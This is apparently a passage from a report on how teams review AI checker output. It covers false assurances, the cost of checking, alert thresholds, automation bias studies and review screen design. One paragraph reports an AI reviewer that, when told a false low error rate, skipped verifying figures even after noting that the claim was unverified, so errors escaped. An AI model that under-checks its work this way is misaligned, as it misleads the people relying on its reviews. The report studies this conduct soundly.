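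False assurances reduced the share of flaws found by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually identify them if it checked.

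Including the results of that separate check raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when it was given false assurances about code it had not seen. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify had worked even better in early tests, but the improvement did not carry over to new code.

Liu and Gao suggest that the model looks for something after an alarm but has a reason to stop looking after an assurance. A supervisor who sees "checked" could respond the same way, but their experiment included no human reviewers. People may also treat alarms differently, since the Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment relied more on an AI's mark than on a colleague's when the mark was too harsh.

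### How errors return as data

Some missed errors go back into the checker as reference data. Suppose the team keeps passed items for later comparison, and one of them is a supplier record with the wrong bank account. When the checker compares later payments with that record, it passes payments to the wrong account and flags payments to the right one. At 40 misses a week, about 2,000 wrong items could enter the reference data each year.

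Training labels carry a similar risk. If the team retrains its checker and labels every item that passed as "sound", the 40 missed errors become examples of sound items. If the team then tests the checker against the same labels, it appears to have found all 160 known errors, a recall of 100%, although its true recall is 80%. To avoid this, the team can store each item's review history with it and use an item as reference data or a "sound" training example only if someone has compared it with the source.

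### How much checking is worth its cost

Reading every pass at five minutes each would take the team about 780 hours a week. Finding each error would take about 28 hours if analysts caught 28 of the 40 misses, or about 39 hours if they caught only 20.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a similar figure, the break-even defect cost, which is the time a tool or shortcut saves divided by the number of extra errors it lets through. If an escaped error takes longer than this to deal with later, the tool or shortcut isn't worth using.

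Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The break-even point was about 47 minutes per wrong answer, and most clients would probably consider a bad recommendation worse than losing that much time.

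Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend on each item, assuming that if an item contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average search time. This exponential rule comes from search theory that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15, with fewer found in each extra minute.

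Suppose a share q of items is wrong, each error takes R minutes to repair, and an escaped error costs c minutes later. The expected cost of an item is then:

V + q × [chance of finding the error × R + chance of missing it × c]

At the start of the search, each minute of checking saves q × (c − R)/κ minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if this saving is more than one minute, so q must exceed κ/(c − R). In Lijo's example, the average search takes 5 minutes (κ), a repair takes 10 minutes (R) and an escaped error loses 600 minutes (c). The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

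Above that rate, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ break-even rate), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies Lijo's figures to the imaginary team:

| Group of items | Share wrong | Best checking time per item | Share wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 flagged items | 24.6% | 16.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 9,350 passed items | 0.43% | None | 0.43% |
| A risky group of 1,000 passes with 20 errors | 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |

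Given these figures, analysts should spend about 182 hours a week on the flags and not review the passes. Spending one minute on each pass would take 156 hours and catch about 7 errors, saving only about 71 hours of later work. After the review, the flagged items would still contain twice as many errors per item as the unread passes.

The advice depends heavily on how long checking takes and how much time escaped errors waste. Checking the passes starts to save time overall if an escaped error wastes more than about 20 hours, or if analysts can check a pass in less than 2.5 minutes on average. It would break even if the checker's misses doubled to 80 a week. Checking a risky group can be worthwhile even when checking every pass is not. For the group in the last row, 72 hours of checking would save about 113 hours later. Weighing checking time against the time lost to missed errors can also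 help decide which single items a checker should flag.

In the model, as long as an AI system's error rate stays above break-even, a reviewer who knows that rate and checks for the best length of time always leaves the same error rate in the finished work, here 0.85%. A more accurate system lets the reviewer work faster but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work. To reduce those errors, the manager has to make them easier to find, for example by putting the source beside each claim.

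### Why over-trust is faster and worse

A reviewer who thinks the AI is more accurate than it is will check too little. Lijo calculates the effect for a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value. If this reviewer still does some checking, they save about 12 minutes of review time per item but miss ten times as many errors. Dealing with those errors takes so long that the reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per item overall.

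If the reviewer instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, the unnecessary checking adds only about 7 minutes per item. On these assumptions, a reviewer who is unsure of the rate should lean toward assuming a higher one.

The imaginary team can reasonably skip checking passes while 0.43% of them are wrong. Suppose a new type of fraud then raises the misses from 40 to 200 a week, or 2.1% of passes, and nobody notices. The best response would be to spend 4.6 minutes checking each pass. If the team keeps skipping them, it appears to save about 740 hours a week in checking and repairs, so a manager who tracks only its speed would see nothing wrong. But the team also lets through about 121 errors a week that it could have caught, and these take about 1,210 hours to deal with later.

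The team also has to measure its error rate. To certify with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, it would need about 350 audits in a row without an error. Reading some of the items the checker passed therefore has a benefit that the model leaves out, since it can warn the team that the checker has become worse.

### How far to trust the model

To simplify review, the model assumes that each item has at most one important error, that repairs always work, and that reviewers never mistake a sound item for a wrong one. It also assumes that enough searching will find any error, but an analyst who lacks access to the right source may never find it, however long they look.

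Checking the passes is even less worthwhile when the errors the checker misses are hard to find. If they take an average of 10 minutes to find instead of 5, the break-even rate for passes doubles to about 1.7%. Better access to sources would shorten the search and could make the passes worth checking.

Lijo tested other assumptions about how the chance of finding an error grows with time. The formula for the best checking time no longer held, but the result about over-trust did. In all 12 comparisons, over-trusting reviewers were at least as fast and let at least as many errors through. In 11 of them, they were faster and let more errors through.

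The harm from a missed error is probably the hardest figure to estimate. Ten hours may be reasonable for a wrong entry in an internal spreadsheet. The repayment the Australian department sought from Deloitte equals about 490 hours of work at an assumed A$200 an hour. No number of hours could adequately measure the harm to the sub-postmasters who were wrongfully prosecuted. If some types of error can do much more harm than others, managers should calculate a separate break-even rate for each type, and may decide to check the most serious types whatever the rate.

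Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. It checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and some briefs had one planted error. It could look up the original figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

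When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either none of the figures or all nine, switching between the two at error rates of 2% to 5%. A full check caught every planted error, whereas the exponential rule assumes that some chance of missing an error remains however much the reviewer checks.

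In another test, 30% of briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and errors escaped in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Based on the stated times per lookup and per escaped error, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, so errors escaped only when it didn't look up such a figure.

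The result supports the prediction that over-trust makes review faster and worse, but it comes from one model that had explicit costs in its instructions. Human analysts rarely have such figures and can also become tired or bored. Lijo warned the AI reviewer to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified but still checked nothing.

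## Setting the threshold at which the checker calls for human review

Lijo's break-even rate shows which groups of items are worth a person's time. Setting the checker's threshold applies the same reasoning to single items.

### From a score to a flag

A raw score only ranks items. A payment with a score of 0.30 looks more suspicious than one with 0.20, but that doesn't mean 30% of payments with a score of 0.30 are wrong. To estimate the actual share, the manager takes past items with known answers, sorts them into bands by score and counts the wrong ones in each band. If 3 of 200 past payments with scores near 0.30 were wrong, a new payment with that score has about a 1.5% chance of being wrong. The past items have to include some that the checker passed, or the manager will learn nothing about the lower scores.

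Wrong items usually score higher than sound ones, but the scores overlap. An odd but genuine payment can score higher than a careful forgery, so no threshold separates wrong items from sound ones completely. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better checker, or better information about the items, can reduce both at the same time.

When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms even if the checker is good, as Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out for very sensitive detectors in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. The imaginary team's checker flags only 5% of sound items, but most of its flags are false alarms because there are 49 sound items for every wrong one. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a threshold here, because this checker is right on 94.7% of items, while one that passed everything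 would be right on 98%.

### When a flag is worth its cost

Suppose a review takes r minutes, the analyst catches an error in a flagged item with probability d, and an escaped error costs c minutes later. If an item has a chance p of being wrong, reviewing it saves p × d × c minutes on average. The review is worthwhile when this saving exceeds r, so the checker should flag the item if:

p > r ÷ (d × c)

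If a review takes five minutes and has a 90% chance of catching an error, and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, the cut-off is 5 ÷ 540, or about 0.93%. The checker should therefore flag an item if more than about one in 108 such items is wrong, even if the item is almost certainly sound. This is close to the 0.85% from Lijo's formula, although that formula assumes the reviewer can stop at any time and this rule assumes a review of fixed length. Subtracting ten minutes for repairing the error would barely change the cut-off.

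The cut-off depends on how much time an escaped error wastes. It falls to 0.09% if the error wastes 100 hours and rises to 9.3% if it wastes one hour. It also rises when analysts are poor at catching the error, reaching 1.7% at a 50% catch rate, because review is less useful when analysts often miss the error.

The rule leaves out commission errors. If analysts wrongly "correct" 1% of the sound items they review, and each such mistake also loses 600 minutes, the cut-off more than doubles to about 2%. A manager who sees analysts making harmful changes to sound items has a reason to flag fewer items.

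The threshold should depend on the chance of error among the items just below it. The imaginary team's passed items have an average chance of error below the cut-off, but the chance for the highest-scoring ones may be well above it.

### Three thresholds for the imaginary team

The middle row of this table shows the team's current setting, and the other two rows use assumed figures. The lower threshold includes the risky group from the earlier example, which has 1,000 passes, 20 of them wrong.

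| Threshold | Flags | False alarms | Misses | Review hours | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (assumed) | 300 | 170 | 70 | 25 | 83 |
| Present | 650 | 490 | 40 | 54 | 56 |
| Lower (assumed) | 1,650 | 1,470 | 20 | 138 | 38 |

Review hours assume five minutes per flag. Escaped errors include the checker's misses and the 10% of correctly flagged errors that analysts overlook.

Moving from the higher threshold to the present one flags 350 more items, of which 30 (8.6%) contain errors. Moving to the lower one flags another 1,000, of which 2% contain errors. Both rates are above the 0.93% cut-off, so the lower threshold is the best of the three under the rule. Counting each escaped error as ten hours, the weekly total is 855 hours at the higher threshold, 614 at the present one and 518 at the lower one. The remaining 8,350 passes contain 20 errors (0.24%), so sending them all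 to people would take more time than it saved.

At the lower threshold, analysts find an error in about one of every nine flags instead of one in four. The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that analysts still read just as carefully.

### When staff hours run out

The team may not have 138 hours. If it has only 54, it can review at most 650 items, even if the cost rule calls for more, and its best option is to review the 650 with the highest scores.

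Lowering the threshold without adding staff can cause analysts to catch far fewer errors. Suppose the checker flags 1,650 items and analysts review them in order of arrival until their hours run out. They will see about 71 of the 180 wrong items in the queue and catch about 64, compared with 144 at the present threshold. If they tried to review the whole queue instead, they would have two minutes for each flag. If the stakes vary between items, the team should rank them by the expected saving per minute of review instead of by score alone.

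A manager can also use the table to argue for more staff. Each extra hour of review saves about nine hours of later trouble for a team that has enough staff for only the higher threshold, and about two hours for a team at the present threshold.

Fixing the number of reviews can hide a rise in fraud. If fraud doubles, the team still reviews 650 items and its workload looks normal, but many more suspicious items fall below the cutoff. The manager should therefore record the lowest score reviewed each week. If that score rises, more suspicious items are going unread.

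### The best setting for the tool may be wrong for the team

Engineers often tune a detector on its own, before giving it to the people who will use it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically why this can go wrong. They considered cockpits, power plant control rooms and automated factories, where an alarm system monitors a process and a person investigates when the alarm sounds. In their model, the alarm and the person receive separate noisy signals about the process, which are partly correlated.

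Sorkin and Woods found that the combined performance of an alarm and the person monitoring it depends heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacts with the person's monitoring strategy. The threshold that gives the alarm alone its best balance of detections and false alarms does not give the best combined performance. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. They analyzed a model, so their results don't show how large the gain would be in an audit team.

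Suppose the extra false alarms at the lower threshold wear down the imaginary team's analysts, and their catch rate on flagged errors falls from 90% to 80%. They would then catch 144 of the 180 flagged errors, the same number as at the higher threshold, but the team would spend another 83 hours a week. The lower threshold costs less overall only if the catch rate stays above about 85%.

### Compliance and reliance

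People respond to a checker through compliance, which is acting on a flag, and reliance, which is relaxing when there is no flag. The distinction came out of an experiment in Meyer's (2001) *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students used a warning light to help them sort items in a simulated production plant. The students adjusted only partly to the light's accuracy and kept responding to it even when it carried no useful information. They found a useless warning especially hard to ignore when it was built into the display they were judging.

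Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* developed the distinction further. In principle, compliance should depend on the share of flags that are right (25% for the imaginary team), and reliance should depend on the share of passes that are right (99.57%). False alarms would then weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching for faults on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read and required mental arithmetic. One group worked unaided, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in only 60% of the 80 test trials. One of these imperfect alarms gave 32 false alarms and missed no faults, while the other missed 32 of the 40 faults and gave no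 false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Ability to tell faults from normal readings (higher is better) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect alarm | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

Students whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse at finding faults than students with no alarm. They responded slowly even to real alarms, presumably because they were checking the gauge first, and they still accepted about a third of the false ones. When their alarm was silent, they also steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even though their alarm never missed a fault and they could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. False alarms therefore reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

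Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms do more harm than misses is too simple a guide for setting an AI checker's threshold. They tested groups of only seven or eight students, half of all trials contained a fault, and missing a fault carried no greater penalty than a false alarm. Students also had to watch the gauge when the alarm missed 80% of faults, and they found 95% of the faults it missed. An analyst has no such pressure to keep checking when only one in 234 of the items the checker passes contains an error. Because real checkers do miss errors, the distrust that made students watch the gauge while the alarm was silent could be useful in an office, if analysts have time to act on it.

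The result could come from using alarms that were perfect in one respect. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each one. Both colours were sometimes wrong. Green's accuracy made no significant difference to how far students followed red, but red's accuracy affected how they responded to green. With green right 90% of the time, a green cue made students less inclined to report a 3 when red was right 95% of the time, but had no reliable effect when red was right only 75% of the time.

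One explanation for the asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues doubt this explanation in its simple form, because their students saw a cue before every image and learned after every answer whether they were right. People may instead be more afraid of missing something, so that any sign of unreliability makes them keep looking.

Raising a threshold may therefore make analysts less careful with the passes just when the passes contain more errors, because the flags become more accurate and analysts trust the checker more. The size of this effect in real work is unknown, and it may be small where errors are so rare that analysts are already less careful with the passes.

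### Searching where the checker found nothing

Mammography gives a closer parallel to rare errors. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Their participants, who were not radiologists, learned to recognise a cancer that the researchers had pasted into real mammograms, and usually answered within a second or two. In the main condition, 2% of images contained the cancer, the same as the prevalence of errors in the imaginary team's work.

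With no marks on the images, 24 participants missed 10.2% of the cancers when cancers were rare, but only 0.7% when half of the images contained one. Rarity alone therefore made the search much less reliable. Another 24 people did the task with a red box meant to show where the cancer was. The box surrounded 60% of the cancers, appeared in the wrong place for 20% and was absent for the other 20%.

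| Red box | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| No tool in use | 10.2% |
| Around the cancer | 5.6% |
| In the wrong place | 14.8% |
| Absent, with the tool in use | 25.8% |

A correct box roughly halved the number of cancers people missed, but when the tool showed nothing, they missed two and a half times as many as people without the tool. When the cases are weighted by how often each occurred, participants with the tool missed about 11.5% of cancers, about the same as participants without it.

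The harm was less clear in a harder version, where participants looked for any of four cancers or four benign masses. People without the tool missed 20.0% of the cancers. People with it missed about 10% overall (3.0% when the box was right, 24.4% when it was in the wrong place and 16.3% when it was absent). However, they also reported a mass in about 36% of normal images, compared with 13% for people without the tool, so some of the improvement may reflect a greater readiness to report a mass. Each experiment also used different people, so differences between the groups could account for part of these results.

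Kunar and colleagues rightly caution that trained readers may be less easily misled. Still, a manager whose team reads the documents the checker passes should not assume that analysts catch as many errors in them as they would without the tool. The misplaced box also has an equivalent in office work. If the checker flags a contract because of its date and the payment terms are wrong, the analyst may check the date and close the file, but the team will record the flag as a success. When setting the threshold, the manager should count such a flag as a miss unless analysts reliably find the unflagged error.

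### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

A threshold divides items between people and the machine, and it can do so in other ways than simply flagging items for review. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025; January 2026 version used here), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for the best division in a large fact-checking experiment. Paid online participants in the United States judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities against known answers, so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

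In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web and earned money for accuracy. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right on 62% of statements, much better than chance, but when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by following the AI.

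People also put in less effort when the AI gave a confident rating, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. This resembles complacency, but they still overruled the AI too often. The main cause appears to have been overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Participants who had consulted no outside source were especially badly calibrated.

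Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict how well different arrangements would work, then tested five of them on about 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each arrangement.

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
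| People decide everything | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when sure, people decide the rest | Only the share of true statements among the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when sure, people decide the rest | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, with human time counted as zero for those the AI decided. Letting the AI decide when it was sure gave the best accuracy and took less than half the human time. When people had only the statements the AI was unsure about, seeing its probability made almost no difference. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, rather than from having both consider the same statement.

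This is more encouraging than the routing results of Shi and colleagues, who gained nothing by using confidence to choose between people and a model. But the researchers in this study had tens of thousands of labelled statements from one database to adjust the AI's probabilities. Few review teams have comparable data, and a new kind of error would make an old adjustment misleading.

A manager should not copy the cut-offs of 33% and 69%. The experiment counted every wrong answer equally, so it made sense to let the AI decide a statement even when it had a 30% chance of misjudging it. When an escaped error loses ten hours and a review takes five minutes, the cost rule calls for human review of anything above 0.93%. The participants were also laypeople who spent less than a minute on each statement, and a professional who opens the sources might beat the AI even where its confidence is high.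 A manager can still use the experiment's method of comparing people with the AI at each level of its score to see where human review helps and where it only adds time.

### One flag or several grades

A single grade of flag does not show analysts which flagged items are more likely to be wrong. Of the imaginary team's 650 flagged items, the 300 with the highest scores are wrong 43% of the time and the other 350 only 8.6% of the time, on the assumed figures. An analyst who cannot tell the two groups apart will probably give both the same attention. Lijo's formula gives a best checking time of about 20 minutes per item for the first group and about 12 for the second. Using two grades of flag instead of one would cut total checking time from 182 hours a week to 166 and leave the same number of errors in the finished work.

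Three levels may be as useful as an exact score. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) did as well as people who saw the exact figure. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to a traffic light, although their participants saw numbers, not colours. The experiment did not include a two-way flag, so it does not show whether three levels are better than two.

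Grading alerts does not undo the harm from too many false alarms. In a dissertation on cockpit displays that warn pilots of nearby aircraft, Colcombe compared two-stage with three-stage alerts while participants also steered or held information in memory. Lower alert thresholds, which produced more false alarms, hurt performance on those other tasks. Showing how likely a conflict was did not reduce this harm. Grading a checker's flags also does not reduce interruptions if the analyst still has to open every amber item.

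The middle grade may even do harm. The radiologists described earlier treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that they became more accurate when they saw a confident AI assessment, particularly one that ruled out disease, but less accurate when they saw an uncertain one. The fact-checkers lost almost nothing when the researchers hid the AI's probability on uncertain statements. A manager could therefore use the grades to decide who reviews an item and for how long, without showing the analyst a middle grade.

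## Arranging each review so that analysts judge for themselves

Once the threshold has sent an item to an analyst, the design of the review screen affects whether they examine the item or simply agree with the checker. The designer chooses when the checker's verdict appears, what evidence appears beside it and how much work it takes to disagree. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have people decide before they see the verdict, and AI explanations can make people worse at catching errors, though both practices are commonly recommended.

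### Judging before seeing the verdict

Some hospitals use checklists and enforced pauses to interrupt a doctor's quick first impression. This is called cognitive forcing, which means arranging a decision so that people have to think before they make it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed photographs of meals to 199 participants recruited online in the United States. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

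Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs. They made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
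| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a short delay. The benefit was also smaller for the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right answers from 3% to 9%. The share of answers copied from the AI fell from 30% to 26%, but this could have been due to chance.

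Forcing hardly changed accuracy across all meals, so it must have lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right, from about 72% to 67% judging by the averages. When the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, this loss roughly cancels out the gain on the meals it gets wrong. If the same changes occurred with a checker that is right on 95% of items, overall accuracy would fall by nearly four points. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if missing an error did far more harm than wrongly rejecting a good verdict, as it often does in audit or fraud work.

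Clinicians have gained less from judging first. Doing so did not help in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a customised GPT system that combined the clinician's view with the AI's and criticised both. Clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 9.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis than those using conventional resources, and clinicians who judged first and then used the AI for a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups could have been due to chance.

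*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants in total. In one, by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, by Cabitza and colleagues, medical readers were more accurate when they saw the AI's opinion first, but its errors also influenced them more. Some readers who judged first clung to their first answer, and others came to trust the AI too much.

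Time pressure may explain some of these differences. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people relied more on the AI when they had little time for the final decision, and more on themselves when they had longer to look before seeing its answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. Experts abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Having analysts judge first is therefore unlikely to help much if they are rushing to clear a queue.

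Analysts who judge first have to form an opinion, but they may still drop it once they see the checker's verdict. If the software stores both the first and the final verdict, the manager can see how well each analyst does unaided and how often they abandon a right answer after seeing the checker's. The team could also require an analyst who changes a verdict to cite the evidence that prompted the change. That rule is easy to adopt, but none of these experiments tested it.

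In the imaginary team, analysts work through a queue of 650 flags, so they already know that the checker has flagged every item. But three in four flags are false alarms, so analysts still have to judge whether each item contains an error. The screen can still hide which part of the item the checker flagged and why. Hiding the location matters because a misplaced mark can draw attention away from the real error, as the misplaced boxes seem to have done in Kunar and colleagues' mammogram experiment.

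### Passages, explanations and the full source

Once the checker's verdict appears, the analyst needs something to test it against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information. They gave 162 online participants tables of answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

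The last two columns of the table are worked out from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Supporting information | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
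| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in error detection was not. People given an explanation were fastest and accepted nearly every right answer, but caught only about two in five wrong ones. They also reported more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts, although they trusted the explanations no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs.

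The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its responses sometimes included objections. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations from a model that actually checks for faults could be more useful. Even so, Sánchez is concerned that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than it deserves, and notes that the clinical studies in that review had not tested this directly.

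Participants who saw the paragraphs wrongly rejected about one in six correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm the answer. The full article worked better than an explanation for answers that summarised several points, such as a study's main finding. For simple facts, such as a location, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. A review screen can therefore show the most relevant passages first and put the full source one click away.

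How the software finds those passages also matters. Irons and colleagues' system searched for words from the AI's own answer. If the AI's answer is that a contract allows 30 days for payment, such a search will favour the clause that mentions 30 days and may miss a later amendment that changes the period to 60. Searching for words from the question, such as "payment terms", would be safer.

In real work, some analysts will not open the source. Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's answers about an article if the participant had not opened the supporting information. In the groups with paragraphs or explanations, they also excluded them if the participant had opened it for fewer than four of the five answers. Their catch rates therefore describe people who looked at the evidence. Showing the passage by default, instead of behind a button, removes one reason for skipping it.

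Other experiments give little support to explanations as a safeguard. Romeo and Conti report that explanations often made people more confident or trusting without helping them spot the AI's mistakes. In a study of radiologists, heatmaps highlighting suspicious areas improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. Offering several styles of explanation did not help people detect errors. Very simple explanations made the problem worse in one study, and complex ones overloaded people in another. Listing alternative answers doesn't solve the problem either, since people in Shi and colleagues' experiment rarely chose the right alternative when the model's top answer was wrong.

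Romeo and Conti conclude that designers should try to get people to verify the AI's output, and that better explanations alone are unlikely to be enough. Their review covers very different tasks, so it doesn't show how large an effect any one design would have in an audit office. But they agree with Irons and colleagues that people need material they can check for themselves. For example, an analyst can compare the two figures in "Invoice total: £4,150; ledger entry: £4,510", whereas "The amount appears inconsistent with supporting records" encourages them to accept the checker's judgment without verifying it.

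### The effort it takes to disagree

An analyst who rejects an AI's figure often has to find and enter the right one, while accepting it takes one click. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work makes people accept more errors. Their 2,784 online participants in the United States each checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen presented each figure as an AI's answer, although the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves.

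Half of the participants only had to say whether a figure was right. The other half also had to enter the correct value if they said it was wrong. The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and gave half of the participants the chance to win a bonus for accuracy. Only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong, counted towards the results.

Participants who had to supply a correct value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work therefore made people less willing to object but no less accurate overall. That reluctance is still a problem where a missed error does much more harm than an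 unnecessary correction.

Analysts' judgments of a checker's flags can be biased if one verdict takes more work than the other. If confirming a flag means working out the correction, while dismissing it takes one click, a tired analyst has a reason to dismiss real errors. If only dismissals require a written justification, the analyst has a reason to confirm false alarms. The team should therefore ask for the same small task after either verdict, such as marking the line in the source that settles the matter.

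Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge whether the AI is right and another could make the corrections. The first group would then gain nothing by accepting an error. They did not test this arrangement, and one drawback is that whoever makes the corrections has to find their place in the file.

How many errors participants caught depended more on the kind of error than on the correction box. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as valid, even though every screen listed those rules. Displaying a rule does not ensure that people can apply it, so a team may need to send some types of item to a specialist.

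Time logs could not have been used to tell which participants were catching the errors. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether or not they judged it correctly, and almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on right ones. Time logs can therefore help identify reviews too short for anyone to have read the source, but they can't confirm that an analyst who took a normal amount of time understood it.

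### Who does the reviewing

A week before the task, 1,230 of Beck and colleagues' participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI less favourably caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But the researchers could not randomly assign attitudes, so the sceptics may have done better for other reasons.

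The finding is more useful for planning trials of a new checker than for hiring, since it would be a mistake to hire only people who dislike AI. Volunteers for a trial are likely to be enthusiasts, and if they miss more of the tool's errors than their colleagues would, the trial will understate how well human review will work. If the team instead judges the checker by how often reviewers object, it will overrate the checker. Choosing the testers at random avoids both problems.

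Showing people some of the AI's mistakes at the start may not make them more careful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who first saw three wrong figures from the AI did no better on the rest than those who first saw three correct ones. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first relied on it less and made fewer errors, but then underestimated what it could do. The two tasks differed, and three examples may be too few to change people's existing opinions of AI.

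### Accountability and pay

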